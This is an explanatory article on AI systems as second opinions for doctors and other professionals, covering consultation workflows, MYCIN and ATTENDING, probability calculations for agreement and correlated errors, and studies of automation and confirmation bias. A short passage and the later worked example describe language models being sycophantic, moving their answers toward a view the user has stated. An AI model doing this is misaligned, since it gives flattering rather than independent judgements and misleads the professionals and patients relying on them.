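# Using an AI System as a Second Opinion on Professional Decisions

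## What is an AI second opinion, and how does it differ from a colleague's?

An AI second opinion is an AI system's judgement on a case about which a professional has already formed a view. The professional seeks or receives it to confirm or challenge that view, and still makes the decision. Doctors, judges and others now consult AI systems this way, although most research on the practice comes from medicine.

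Screening for skin cancer offers a simple example. A melanographer is a technician, often with a background in nursing, who photographs patients' skin and picks out the moles that a doctor should examine. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed one who judges a mole herself before turning to the software that analyses the image. "I pop the AI on and then it's a nice confirmation," she told them. She said the software might catch something she had not thought of, though it shouldn't if she had done her own part properly. The confirmation makes her surer, but whether she has good reason to be surer depends on how often the software would also have agreed with her when she was wrong.

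### What human second opinions are for

Doctors usually recommend a second opinion because the symptoms are unusual or the condition is complex, and sometimes the patient asks for one. Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, says in a news release on its own research that correcting a diagnosis may get a patient life-saving treatment sooner, stop an unnecessary treatment, or reassure relatives that they need not fear an inherited disease.

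*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the referral diagnosis with the final diagnosis for 286 patients whom primary care staff had referred to Mayo's general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. The two were the same in 36 cases (12%). In 188 cases (66%) the final diagnosis was a more precise version of the original, and in 62 (21%) it was distinctly different.

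That 21% is not the error rate of everyday diagnosis, because someone had found these patients puzzling enough to refer, they all went to a single hospital, and the comparison treats the final diagnosis as correct. The second doctors also met the patients and could order tests, so some of the changes probably came from new evidence rather than better reasoning about the existing evidence. An AI system that reads the same notes as the first doctor can help only with the reasoning.

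### Ways of consulting a system

Much depends on when the professional sees the system's output. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a paper on decision aids, describes two common workflows. In an AI-first workflow, the professional sees the system's recommendation and then decides whether to accept it. In an AI-second workflow, which the paper calls "human-first", the professional makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation.

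*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, summarises a randomised trial of diagnosis by Everett and colleagues. Some doctors in the trial had the AI system as a first opinion (AI-first work) and others had it as a second (AI-second work). In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which also used AI-second work, five junior specialists reached a diagnosis alone and then reviewed a language model's suggestions. Strictly speaking, only AI-second work yields a second opinion from the machine. When the system goes first, the human gives the second opinion, and may find it hard to say afterwards what he or she would have thought without it.

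A concurrent aid keeps its output on the screen while the professional works. One dermatologist told Partridge and colleagues about a program that compares successive photographs of a patient's skin and circles whatever has changed. It circled so many harmless changes that the dermatologist turned it off and compared the pictures by hand.

A background check runs unseen and produces a message only when it detects a problem in the professional's work. MEDIPHOR, a program at Stanford University in the early 1970s, did this for prescriptions, warning of drugs that might interact. *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes a similar program, a "smart" respiratory alarm, although it monitored the patient and the equipment rather than anyone's judgement. It read the signals from a ventilator and could raise 23 different alarms. For example,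 if a patient breathed out less than three quarters of the air that went in, and the volume had just fallen by more than a tenth, the program printed a message to check for a leak around the breathing tube. Over six months and 157 heart-surgery patients, it raised 476 alarms. The nurses found it a useful backup, but the kinds of alarm they valued most came up fewer than six times a month. With any background check, staff must keep reading all the warnings even though the ones that matter are rare.

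Finally, a professional can choose to consult the system only on doubtful cases. An experienced melanographer in the interviews said she used the software just for things she was unsure of. This makes each consultation more useful, because her doubtful moles resemble the Mayo referrals, where a first judgement has a fair chance of being wrong. A colleague who runs the software on every mole will get most of her confirmations on easy cases, where she would have been right anyway.

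### MYCIN and ATTENDING

Researchers were building programs for medical consultation half a century ago. The best known is MYCIN, which advised on antibiotics for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history by the program's makers at Stanford, explains that they first planned a program that would monitor prescriptions in the background and warn of unsuitable antibiotics, much as MEDIPHOR warned of drug interactions. They soon realized that to judge prescriptions, the program would need to know how an expert chooses them, and that with this knowledge it could advise physicians directly. A consultation program also spared them from having to link three separate hospital computers. So they modelled MYCIN on the infectious disease consultant a hospital doctor would otherwise have called.

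MYCIN held its knowledge as several hundred "if–then" rules. One rule was that if an organism takes up a certain stain, is round, and grows in clumps, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is *Staphylococcus*. To identify an organism, the program worked backwards from that goal by finding the rules that could settle the matter, checking their conditions against the data, and asking the physician for any missing facts. The physician could ask why a question was needed, and the program would display the relevant rule in English. The physician entered findings, but MYCIN could not use the physician's own conclusion in its reasoning.

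In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. For each case they gathered ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65% of ratings, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists, whose scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

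The test covered only ten cases, and its result depended as much on the experts as on the program. Even the best-rated prescriber failed to satisfy the experts a third of the time, because they disagreed among themselves about the right treatment. When experts disagree like this, a second opinion that differs from the first does not prove either of them wrong. The test also compared the program with doctors, so it did not show whether doctors would decide better after seeing its advice. The team had planned to test that on the wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's own account, they never ran the experiment, and they retired the infectious disease rules in 1978.

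Perry Miller, an anaesthesiologist at Yale, objected that programs which simulate a doctor's decision-making end up telling doctors how to practise. His own program, ATTENDING, therefore began with the doctor's plan and criticised it (Miller, 1983, *Medical Plan-Analysis*). The doctor chose from menus to describe the patient, the operation and the intended anaesthetic. The program stored the possible techniques as a network of branching choices, each with a list of its risks for different kinds of patient. It traced the doctor's plan as one path through the network, looked for neighbouring paths with fewer risks, and assembled a few paragraphs of English comparing them.

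In an example from Rennels and Miller, a man with severe asthma, who may also have lost fluid, needs an operation, and the doctor proposes to anaesthetise him with thiopental. ATTENDING's critique lists two dangers, a spasm of the airways and a fall in blood pressure. It then suggests ketamine as an alternative, because that drug opens the airways and supports blood pressure. The doctor still makes the choice. ATTENDING was a research prototype, which Miller used experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists, but it is the clearest early case of AI-second work. The doctor's plan determined what the critique was about, but the risks in the network were the same whatever the doctor hoped to hear.

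Present-day language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to move the answer towards the view the user has expressed. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports this problem in its title. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may get a less independent opinion than one who types only the findings.

### How a system differs from a colleague

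Partridge and colleagues spoke to 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand: 17 dermatologists, 6 general practitioners and 7 melanographers. All but five had used AI tools in research or clinical work. Many compared the software with a colleague, but they disagreed about what sort. One general practitioner said having it was like having another person in the room, and called it "swarm intelligence" because it had learned from so many cases. Others regarded it as a peer. One dermatologist, who had second-guessed their own judgment after consulting it, still thought of it as "a less expert colleague, perhaps".

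These are impressions from a sample that the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and they don't measure how accurate the tools were. But the comparison a clinician chooses affects what they do next. A clinician who regards the software as the expert needs a reason to overrule it, while one who regards it as a junior can ignore it without much thought, even when it is right. One dermatologist said they would remove a mole that still looked suspicious even if the software or a colleague called it benign.

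A colleague can examine the patient, whereas an AI system works from what someone enters into it. Image software cannot feel whether a mole is rough or soft, or ask how long it has been there and whether it itches. Language models can ask questions, but a doctor still has to make the observations and type them in. If the doctor has misread a scan or overlooked a swelling, the system will base its answer on that mistake, while a colleague at the bedside might notice it.

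An AI second opinion is also faster and cheaper than a colleague's. A language model now answers a typed question in seconds, for almost nothing. Earlier software took more effort to use. A physician writing on HCPLive, a medical news site, recalls that QMR, an older diagnostic program, was slow to fill with data and took up to six months to master fully. Human second opinions are scarce, so doctors save them for cases that worry them, but they can ask for an AI opinion on every case, including the many in which they have no doubt. Several of the melanoma clinicians consulted the software for reassurance about decisions they already felt confident in.

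Colleagues also differ in their training, so one may specialise in what another tends to miss. Doctors who consult the same AI system get much the same view, though it may vary with how they phrase the question. If the system tends to miss a certain kind of melanoma, it will tend to miss it for all of them.

A doctor who has worked with a colleague for years also knows when to listen to them. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Wang, Li and Jiang, 2026) argues that physicians find it hard to judge what a language model can do, so they often trust it too much or too little. In the study, 37 physicians evaluated a model's analyses of clinical cases. Comparing their verdicts with the model's benchmark scores showed that the scores were a limited guide to the qualities physicians value in clinical reasoning. An AI system also bears no responsibility for its advice. The clinicians in the melanoma study assumed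 that they would be responsible for the decision themselves, which raises legal complications.

### Confidence, error and dependence

One dermatologist said of the software's effect on their practice, "it would be just confidence changes, but that's it." Whether that is a benefit depends on whether the confidence matches how often the professional is right in similar cases. Suppose a dermatologist is 90% sure that each of 100 moles is harmless, and 90 of them are. She is well calibrated, because her confidence matches how often she is right. Now suppose the software agrees with her about all 100 and she becomes 98% sure. If 90 are still the number that are harmless, the agreement has made her calibration worse.

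How much an AI system's agreement should count depends on the kinds of mistake it makes, which are measured by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or reader detects. Software that flags 45 of 50 melanomas has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, so if the software clears 800 of 1,000 harmless moles, its specificity is 80%. A program that flagged every mole would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, because its specificity would be zero. Sensitivity matters to a clinician who wants reassurance that a mole is benign, because software with low sensitivity will also clear many melanomas.

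Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, even when it is wrong. Experienced melanographers told Partridge and colleagues that they saw something like it in new recruits, who used the software to guide their decisions, while experienced staff used it to check decisions they had already made. One melanographer admitted that she still relied on the software, though less than when she started. Beginners have the most to gain from a good adviser but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. One dermatologist had at first expected the tools to help novices most, but had come to believe the opposite.

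The worry about experienced staff is deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse. A professional is dependent on the system when they can no longer work or judge as well without it as they did before they started using it. The melanographer who likes her "nice confirmation" said she stayed cautious with the software because she wondered whether she would lose her clinical skills and what would happen if it were gone tomorrow.

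## How much should an AI's agreement or disagreement change one's confidence?

How much an AI system's answer should change a professional's confidence depends on how often each is right and how often both are wrong on the same question. The calculation is simplest for yes-or-no questions.

### Independent errors

Suppose a radiologist checks a series of X-rays for fractures, and half of them show one. She is right with probability p, whether or not there is a fracture, and an AI system is right with probability q. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system does no worse on the X-rays she gets wrong than on the others.

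They agree when both are right, which has probability pq. They also agree when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and this has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Once the system has agreed with her, the chance that she is right is the share of all agreements in which both are right:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time, an AI system is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 X-rays, both are right about 68 times and both are wrong about 3 times, so 68 of their 71 agreements (96%) are correct. They disagree about the other 29. She is right about 12 of those and the system about 17, so she has a 41% chance of being right when they disagree.

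Her confidence should therefore rise from 80% to 96% when the system agrees and fall to 41% when it disagrees. Averaged over all 100 X-rays, her confidence is still 80%. If she raises it after agreements but doesn't lower it after disagreements, she will be more confident than her record justifies.

The second opinion sorts the X-rays into 71 that she can mostly leave alone and 29 that need more work, but it doesn't correct any mistakes by itself. If she took the system's answer whenever they disagreed, she would be right on 85 of the 100, the same as the system alone. To do better, she has to find out which 12 of the 29 she had right, perhaps by examining the patients again or ordering more scans.

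Writing the formula with odds makes it easier to apply to a single case. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that she is right, and the system's 85% means odds of about 5.7 to 1. Agreement multiplies her odds by 5.7, and disagreement divides them by the same number. If she is only 60% sure about a particular X-ray, agreement raises her confidence to 89%. If she is already 95% sure, it rises to 99%.

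This supports the melanographer's decision to use the software only for moles she was unsure of, but it assumes that the software is as accurate on doubtful cases as on the rest. If the system is right only 60% of the time on the X-rays that leave the radiologist 60% sure, its agreement raises her confidence to 69% at most.

A real example comes from *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, in which radiologists and an AI system judged how far 46 rectal cancers had grown through the bowel wall. The radiologists got 8 wrong and the system got 9 wrong, so the formula predicts that about 95% of their agreements would be correct. They agreed on 35 cancers and were right about 33 (94%). With so few cases, one more error would have lowered that figure by three percentage points.

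When a professional and an AI system disagree, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a program on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. The majority view of the radiologists differed from the program's on 86 occasions and was right on 76 of them (88%). A single radiologist could not count on being right as often, because the majority view of several readers is usually more reliable than one reader's.

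### When both make the same mistakes

A faint fracture is hard for anyone to see, so the radiologist and the system will probably share some errors. Suppose they keep their accuracies of 80% and 85%, but are both wrong on 10 X-rays in 100 instead of 3. They are then both right on 75 and agree on 85, so when they agree, she is right 88% of the time. They disagree on the other 15, and she is right on only 5 of those.

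If each judge's accuracy stays the same, shared errors make agreement weaker evidence and disagreement stronger evidence. In the extreme case, the system misreads only X-rays that she also misreads. Its agreement then raises her confidence only from 80% to 84%, but whenever it disagrees, she is certainly wrong.

Copying has a different effect. Suppose the system repeats her view half the time and otherwise judges independently with its usual 85% accuracy, as a sycophantic language model that has seen her answer might roughly do. When it agrees, she is now right 87% of the time, because many of the agreements are copies. It disagrees half as often, but each disagreement is as informative as before, because the system disagrees only when it has judged independently.

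| In 1,000 X-rays | Independent errors | Both wrong in 10% of cases | System repeats her view half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 750 | 740 |
| Only the radiologist right | 120 | 50 | 60 |
| Only the system right | 170 | 100 | 85 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 100 | 115 |
| Chance she is right after agreement | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Chance she is right after disagreement | 41% | 33% | 41% |

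Errors can overlap even if the system learned nothing from radiologists and never sees the radiologist's answer. Suppose half the X-rays are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, she is right 95% of the time and the system 98%. On the hard ones, she is right 65% of the time and the system 72%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, and their errors are independent within each half. Overall, agreement means she is right 93% of the time rather than 96%. Agreement is almost always correct on the easy X-rays, but only 83% of the time on the hard ones. She should therefore trust an agreement less when she knows the X-ray is difficult.

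Two judges' accuracies don't determine how often they make the same mistakes, so someone has to test both on the same cases. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, did this with chest X-rays from 920 emergency patients in Turkey, using a CT scan made within four hours as the correct answer. An emergency physician missed 67% of nodules and masses, and the AI system missed 37%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same finding about 25% of the time, and they actually did so 22% of the time. For collapsed lungs, the expected overlap was about 4.5% and the actual overlap was 1.5%, a single patient.

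For these two findings, the system was as useful a check as an independent judge would have been. But the study had only one physician, who read the images without knowing anything else about the patients. A radiologist might make more or fewer of the same mistakes as the system.

### Many possible diagnoses

Doctors usually choose among many diagnoses, so a doctor and a system can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose they have the same accuracies as before and make independent errors, but each case has ten wrong diagnoses that are equally likely to be chosen by mistake. Both are still wrong in about 3 cases in 100, but they name the same wrong diagnosis in only a tenth of those, so when they agree, they are right 99.6% of the time. When they disagree, the doctor is right in 38% of cases, the system in 54%, and neither in about 9%.

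Wrong diagnoses are rarely equally likely to be chosen, though. If a rare illness looks like a common one, the doctor and the system may both choose the common one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of language models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If a doctor and a system shared wrong answers that often, the answer they agreed on would be correct about 96% of the time, almost the same as for a yes-or-no question.

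### Rare diseases

In cancer screening, "no cancer" is a much more likely answer than "cancer". If 600 of 100,000 women have breast cancer (6 per 1,000), a reader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity will clear 94,550 women, including 120 with cancer. A woman she clears therefore has about a 1.3 in 1,000 chance of having cancer.

An AI system with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% then reads the same mammograms, and its errors are independent of hers. It also clears 85,005 of the women she cleared, and 18 of them have cancer, so its agreement lowers the risk to about 0.2 per 1,000. It flags the other 9,545, of whom 102 have cancer. Its disagreement raises the risk to only about 1%, because there are about 93 false alarms for every cancer it detects.

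A reader who overrules these objections will nearly always be right, but a second reading still seems worthwhile. The programme already reads the mammograms of women whose average risk is just 0.6%, and a woman whose mammogram draws an objection has a risk of 1%. A second reading also takes little time, whereas a biopsy for every objection would be harder to justify.

The system's agreement matters more when the reader suspects cancer. About 9% of the 5,450 women she flags have it. If the system also flags a woman, her risk rises to 45%, and if the system clears her, it falls to 1.6%. Even a 1.6% risk is higher than that of a woman whom the reader cleared and the system flagged, so a doctor who drops a suspicion because the system disagrees may be making a serious mistake.

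The example depends on the system catching 85% of the cancers that the reader missed. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial program on old mammograms from Norway, each already read by two radiologists (*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*). When they set the program to flag the most suspicious 10%, it flagged 93% of the cancers that screening had found but only 38% of the interval cancers, which come to light in the two years or so after a screening that did not find them.

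About 1.8 per 1,000 women in whom screening had found no cancer later had an interval cancer. The study's counts imply a risk of about 1.2 per 1,000 for the women the program did not flag and about 7 per 1,000 for those it did. So the program's agreement lowered the estimated risk by about a third, compared with more than four fifths in the worked example.

Some of the interval cancers were probably too small to see, or had not yet begun, when the women were screened. The 38% therefore understates how well the program finds cancers that readers overlook. At a stricter setting that flagged only the top 3%, the program picked out 344 interval cancers, 226 of which both radiologists had scored as negative. Only screening trials can show how many such cancers radiologists would find if they looked again.

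### Asking a second model

A doctor who is unsure whether to believe one language model may ask another from a different company. If the second model gives the same answer, that is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be, because language models share far more errors than chance would produce.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions. Among 71 models in one collection, two that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models in another collection, where questions had more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

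Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But the more accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across different companies and designs. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Newer models from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers to a question. Each model picked correctly 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

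If two such models were each right 92% of the time and their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be correct 99% of the time. With that much overlap, it would be correct only about 95% of the time, so the second model's agreement would raise confidence by three percentage points instead of seven.

Consulting more models adds little if they tend to make the same errors. Statisticians estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 1/r, or about 1.8, independent judges.

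Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Together, the models were about as informative as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

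A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a user who sees only the votes can't tell which one.

One possible remedy is to consult models that differ more, provided they are also accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small, freely downloadable ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

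These tests used exam questions and judgements about text, so the exact figures won't carry over to patients. But a doctor has no reason to assume that models that share errors on exams and legal questions will err independently on medical cases.

A human colleague's opinion may not be independent either, if both doctors use the same system. In the study of children's fractures, a measure of agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the program. Some of the increase may have come from the program helping them all find the right answer, but it would also lead them to agree when it was wrong.

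### Peer disagreement

The formula treats the professional as an instrument with a known error rate. Philosophers disagree about whether people should think of their own judgement this way. They usually discuss epistemic peers, two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. On this view, if you and a peer disagree about a yes-or-no question and were equally confident, you should think you are no more likely to be right than they are. The formula gives the same answer, since two equally accurate judges each have a 50% chance of being right when they disagree.

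Elga argues that giving your own view extra weight when you disagree with a peer leads to absurdity. After each disagreement, you would conclude that your peer had probably made the mistake. After enough disagreements, you could decide that you were the better judge without ever checking who was right. A doctor who assumes she is right whenever the software contradicts her could come to distrust it in the same way, without following up any patients.

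Elga also sets out two objections to his view. The first is that people disagree about almost everything interesting, so equal weight seems to require us to give up most of our convictions. The second is that if you have 99 peers, your own careful thinking seems to count for only a hundredth. He notes that a full account would have to consider how independently the peers reached their views, which is the same problem as shared errors between models.

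Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the view that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own, although he admits that it works well in some cases. For example, if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner has any reason to prefer their own. But people reach their views by reasoning from evidence, and one of them may have reasoned better.

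Suppose a scan supports a 20% chance of cancer. One radiologist reads it correctly and says 20%, while her equally experienced colleague reads it carelessly and says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, so their confidence depends only on their two estimates, not on the scan. Kelly objects that this lets an unreasonable opinion become reasonable just because someone holds it. On his total evidence view, the radiologists should consider both the scan and their disagreement, so the one who read it correctly need not move as far.

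Both radiologists think they read the image correctly. Kelly may be right about what the evidence supports, but his view gives them no way to tell, from their own perspective, which of them made the mistake. When nobody can check, the track records in the formula are a safer guide than how sure each radiologist feels. If the radiologist can point to something specific, such as an old injury that explains a shadow, she has good reason to give her own view more weight.

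Elga's account also covers advisers who lack some of your information. He imagines that he has been seeding the clouds, and that a weather forecaster who doesn't know this gives a 5% chance of rain. He should consider what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5%. A doctor can do the same with an AI system by typing in whatever she left out and asking again. If she can't, because the missing fact is how the patient looks or feels, she has to estimate how much it would have changed the answer.

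It is also unclear whether an AI system can be a peer. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, argue that the opacity of machine learning makes it hard to assess how reliable a particular diagnosis is, and that this uncertainty may undermine the doctor's authority. *The Deception of Certainty* quotes their definition of peer disagreement, which requires two equally competent parties, and their question of how much weight the doctor should give the algorithm. They discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin cancer with similar confidence, and suggest that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

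Human experts are opaque too. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance often can't explain how, and colleagues still trust the report. It argues that a colleague nonetheless differs from a model in diagnosis, partly because doctors can question a colleague and hold them accountable. A doctor can use the formula without seeing inside the system if she knows how often it is right about cases like this one and how often its mistakes coincide with hers. But opacity does matter when they disagree about a particular case and she wants to know whether the system has noticed something she missed or has been misled by a mark on the image.

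Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, describe two ways of treating a system as a peer. One is to average the doctor's and the system's probabilities for each diagnosis. If the doctor is 80% sure and the system 85%, the average is 82.5%, whereas the formula for independent judges gives 96%. Averaging doesn't account for two independent opinions being stronger evidence than one, so it makes sense only if the system adds little new information. The other way is to use the system as a second opinion. If it agrees, the doctor may proceed with confidence, and if it disagrees, she weighs the reasons for each recommendation. But how much confidence she gains from agreement depends on how much their errors overlap.

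In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) doubt that AI systems can be considered peers, because qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias don't apply to them as they do to people. They also doubt that exactly one side is right in every disagreement. In their invented example, a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter, and either choice could harm the patient. Accuracy figures can't settle it either, because the disagreement is partly about which risk the patient would rather take.

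## Does the AI's agreement make professionals surer than they should be?

An AI system's agreement makes a professional too sure if it raises her confidence above how often she is right when she and the system agree. To test for this, researchers record her answer and confidence before and after the system answers, then compare them with the correct answer.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

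Suppose a dermatologist judges 200 moles and states as a percentage how sure she is about each. She then sees the software's verdict on each mole and states her confidence again. They agree on 150 moles. Biopsies show that both were right about 132 of these and both wrong about 18, so she was right 88% of the time when they agreed.

| | Moles | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
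|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 132 | 81% | 97% |
| Both wrong | 18 | 73% | 89% |
| All agreements | 150 | 80% | 96% |

She got 88% of these 150 answers right. Her confidence in them was 80% before she saw the software's verdicts, which was eight points too low, and 96% afterwards, which was eight points too high. At 96% she would expect about 6 mistakes, but she made 18.

She could not know at the time which agreements were mistakes, so her confidence was bound to rise on some of the mistakes. But she was less sure about the moles she got wrong than about the others, so she can use her confidence to decide which ones to look at again. She could not do this if agreement had made her 99% sure about every mole.

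A study that reports only a rise in confidence can't show whether the rise was too large. A study that measures confidence on a five-point scale also can't show exactly how far confidence exceeds accuracy, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability.

*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives real figures for the accuracy half of this comparison. 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system that explained its answers. The clinicians got 66% of their 1,508 first diagnoses right, and the system got 80% of the same cases right. They agreed on 1,003 cases, and 853 of those agreements (85%) were correct. A clinician who was about 85% sure after an agreement would therefore have been well calibrated.

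If the clinicians' errors had been independent of the system's, the two would have shared 100 errors instead of 150, and about 89% of their agreements would have been correct. They probably shared more because some moles were hard for both.

Agreement with the system was a more reliable sign of being right for some clinicians than for others. When they agreed with it, the 15 most accurate clinicians were right 92% of the time and the 20 least accurate were right 72% of the time. Chance exaggerates this gap somewhat, because Wies and colleagues ranked the clinicians by their results on these same moles. Even so, a beginner who becomes as confident as an expert when the software agrees will probably be overconfident.

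When a system agrees with a wrong judgement, researchers call it false confirmation. The clinicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 131 of the 150 errors they shared with the system, and these cases made up about a third of all the errors that remained after they had used it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong diagnosis that the system had confirmed, and such cases accounted for two thirds of all errors.

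### Confidence after agreement

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The participants estimated 20 images alone, then did so again two weeks later with an AI program's estimate on the screen. The program was highly accurate on only about half of the images. After each estimate, the participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

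The researchers looked at cases in which a pathologist was more than five percentage points off both times. In 78 of these, the program had made a similar error in the same direction, and the pathologists' average confidence was 3.87. In another 139, the program's figure was more than 15 points away from the pathologist's first estimate, and average confidence was 3.24. So the pathologists were surer of their wrong answers when the program had made a similar error.

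The agreement may not have caused all of this difference. A pathologist and a program are more likely to give similar figures for an image that looks straightforward, and the pathologist might have felt surer about it anyway. Comparing each pathologist's confidence in the same image before and after seeing the program's figure would be better evidence.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight participants gave to the program's figure and to their own first estimate. When the two were close, participants gave the program's figure a weight of 0.60 and their own estimate 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the program's figure and 0.47 for their own estimate. The researchers take this as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief.

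That conclusion is less secure than it appears. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell which one the final answer follows. The researchers also selected the two groups differently. They required both estimates to be wrong in the same direction only in the group where the program's figure was close to the pathologist's. A pathologist may also have good reason to discount a figure far from her own, since the program may have miscounted.

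For half of the images, the participants had a ten-second timer. With the timer, they relied more on the program in general, moving an average of 55% of the way from their own estimate to the program's, compared with 49% without it. It also mattered less how close the program's estimate was to their first one. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but they suggest that automation bias took over instead, so that pathologists in a hurry accepted the program's figure whether or not it matched theirs. The participants' confidence hardly changed (3.63 with the timer and 3.65 without).

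Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, measured how lay people's confidence changed on the same case after they heard advice. The researchers gave 81 volunteers eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each patient, the volunteers chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and chose and rated again. The researchers had written the recommendations so that four agreed with each volunteer's choice and four disagreed.

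Volunteers' confidence rose by an average of 0.96 points when the AI agreed with their diagnosis and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. The average drop was small partly because some volunteers switched diagnoses after the disagreement, and they were 0.24 points surer of the new diagnosis than they had been of the old one. Those who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, still a much smaller change than the rise after agreement. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

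The recommendations agreed or disagreed regardless of whether the volunteer was right, so their agreement was no evidence of a correct diagnosis. The volunteers had no way of knowing this, so they were not foolish to take agreement seriously. The researchers also did not score any diagnosis as correct, so their experiment shows how easily agreement raises confidence, but not how far it raises confidence above accuracy. Doctors may react less strongly because they have more knowledge to check a recommendation against.

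However, doctors do report the same feeling. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud while they planned treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, an AI system gave the doctors a predicted risk, a list of the patient's unusual features, a recommended treatment, or a summary of what other clinicians had done for 100 similar patients, depending on the case.

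When the doctors agreed with the system, most often they already had an assessment or a plan, and the system's information matched it. One doctor had decided against giving fluids and then learned that most clinicians had done the same, which gave "a little reassurance". Another became more confident in a plan to try fluids before drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman and colleagues did not count the many cases in which a doctor agreed with the system but denied that it had influenced them. It was much rarer for a doctor without a plan to adopt the system's.

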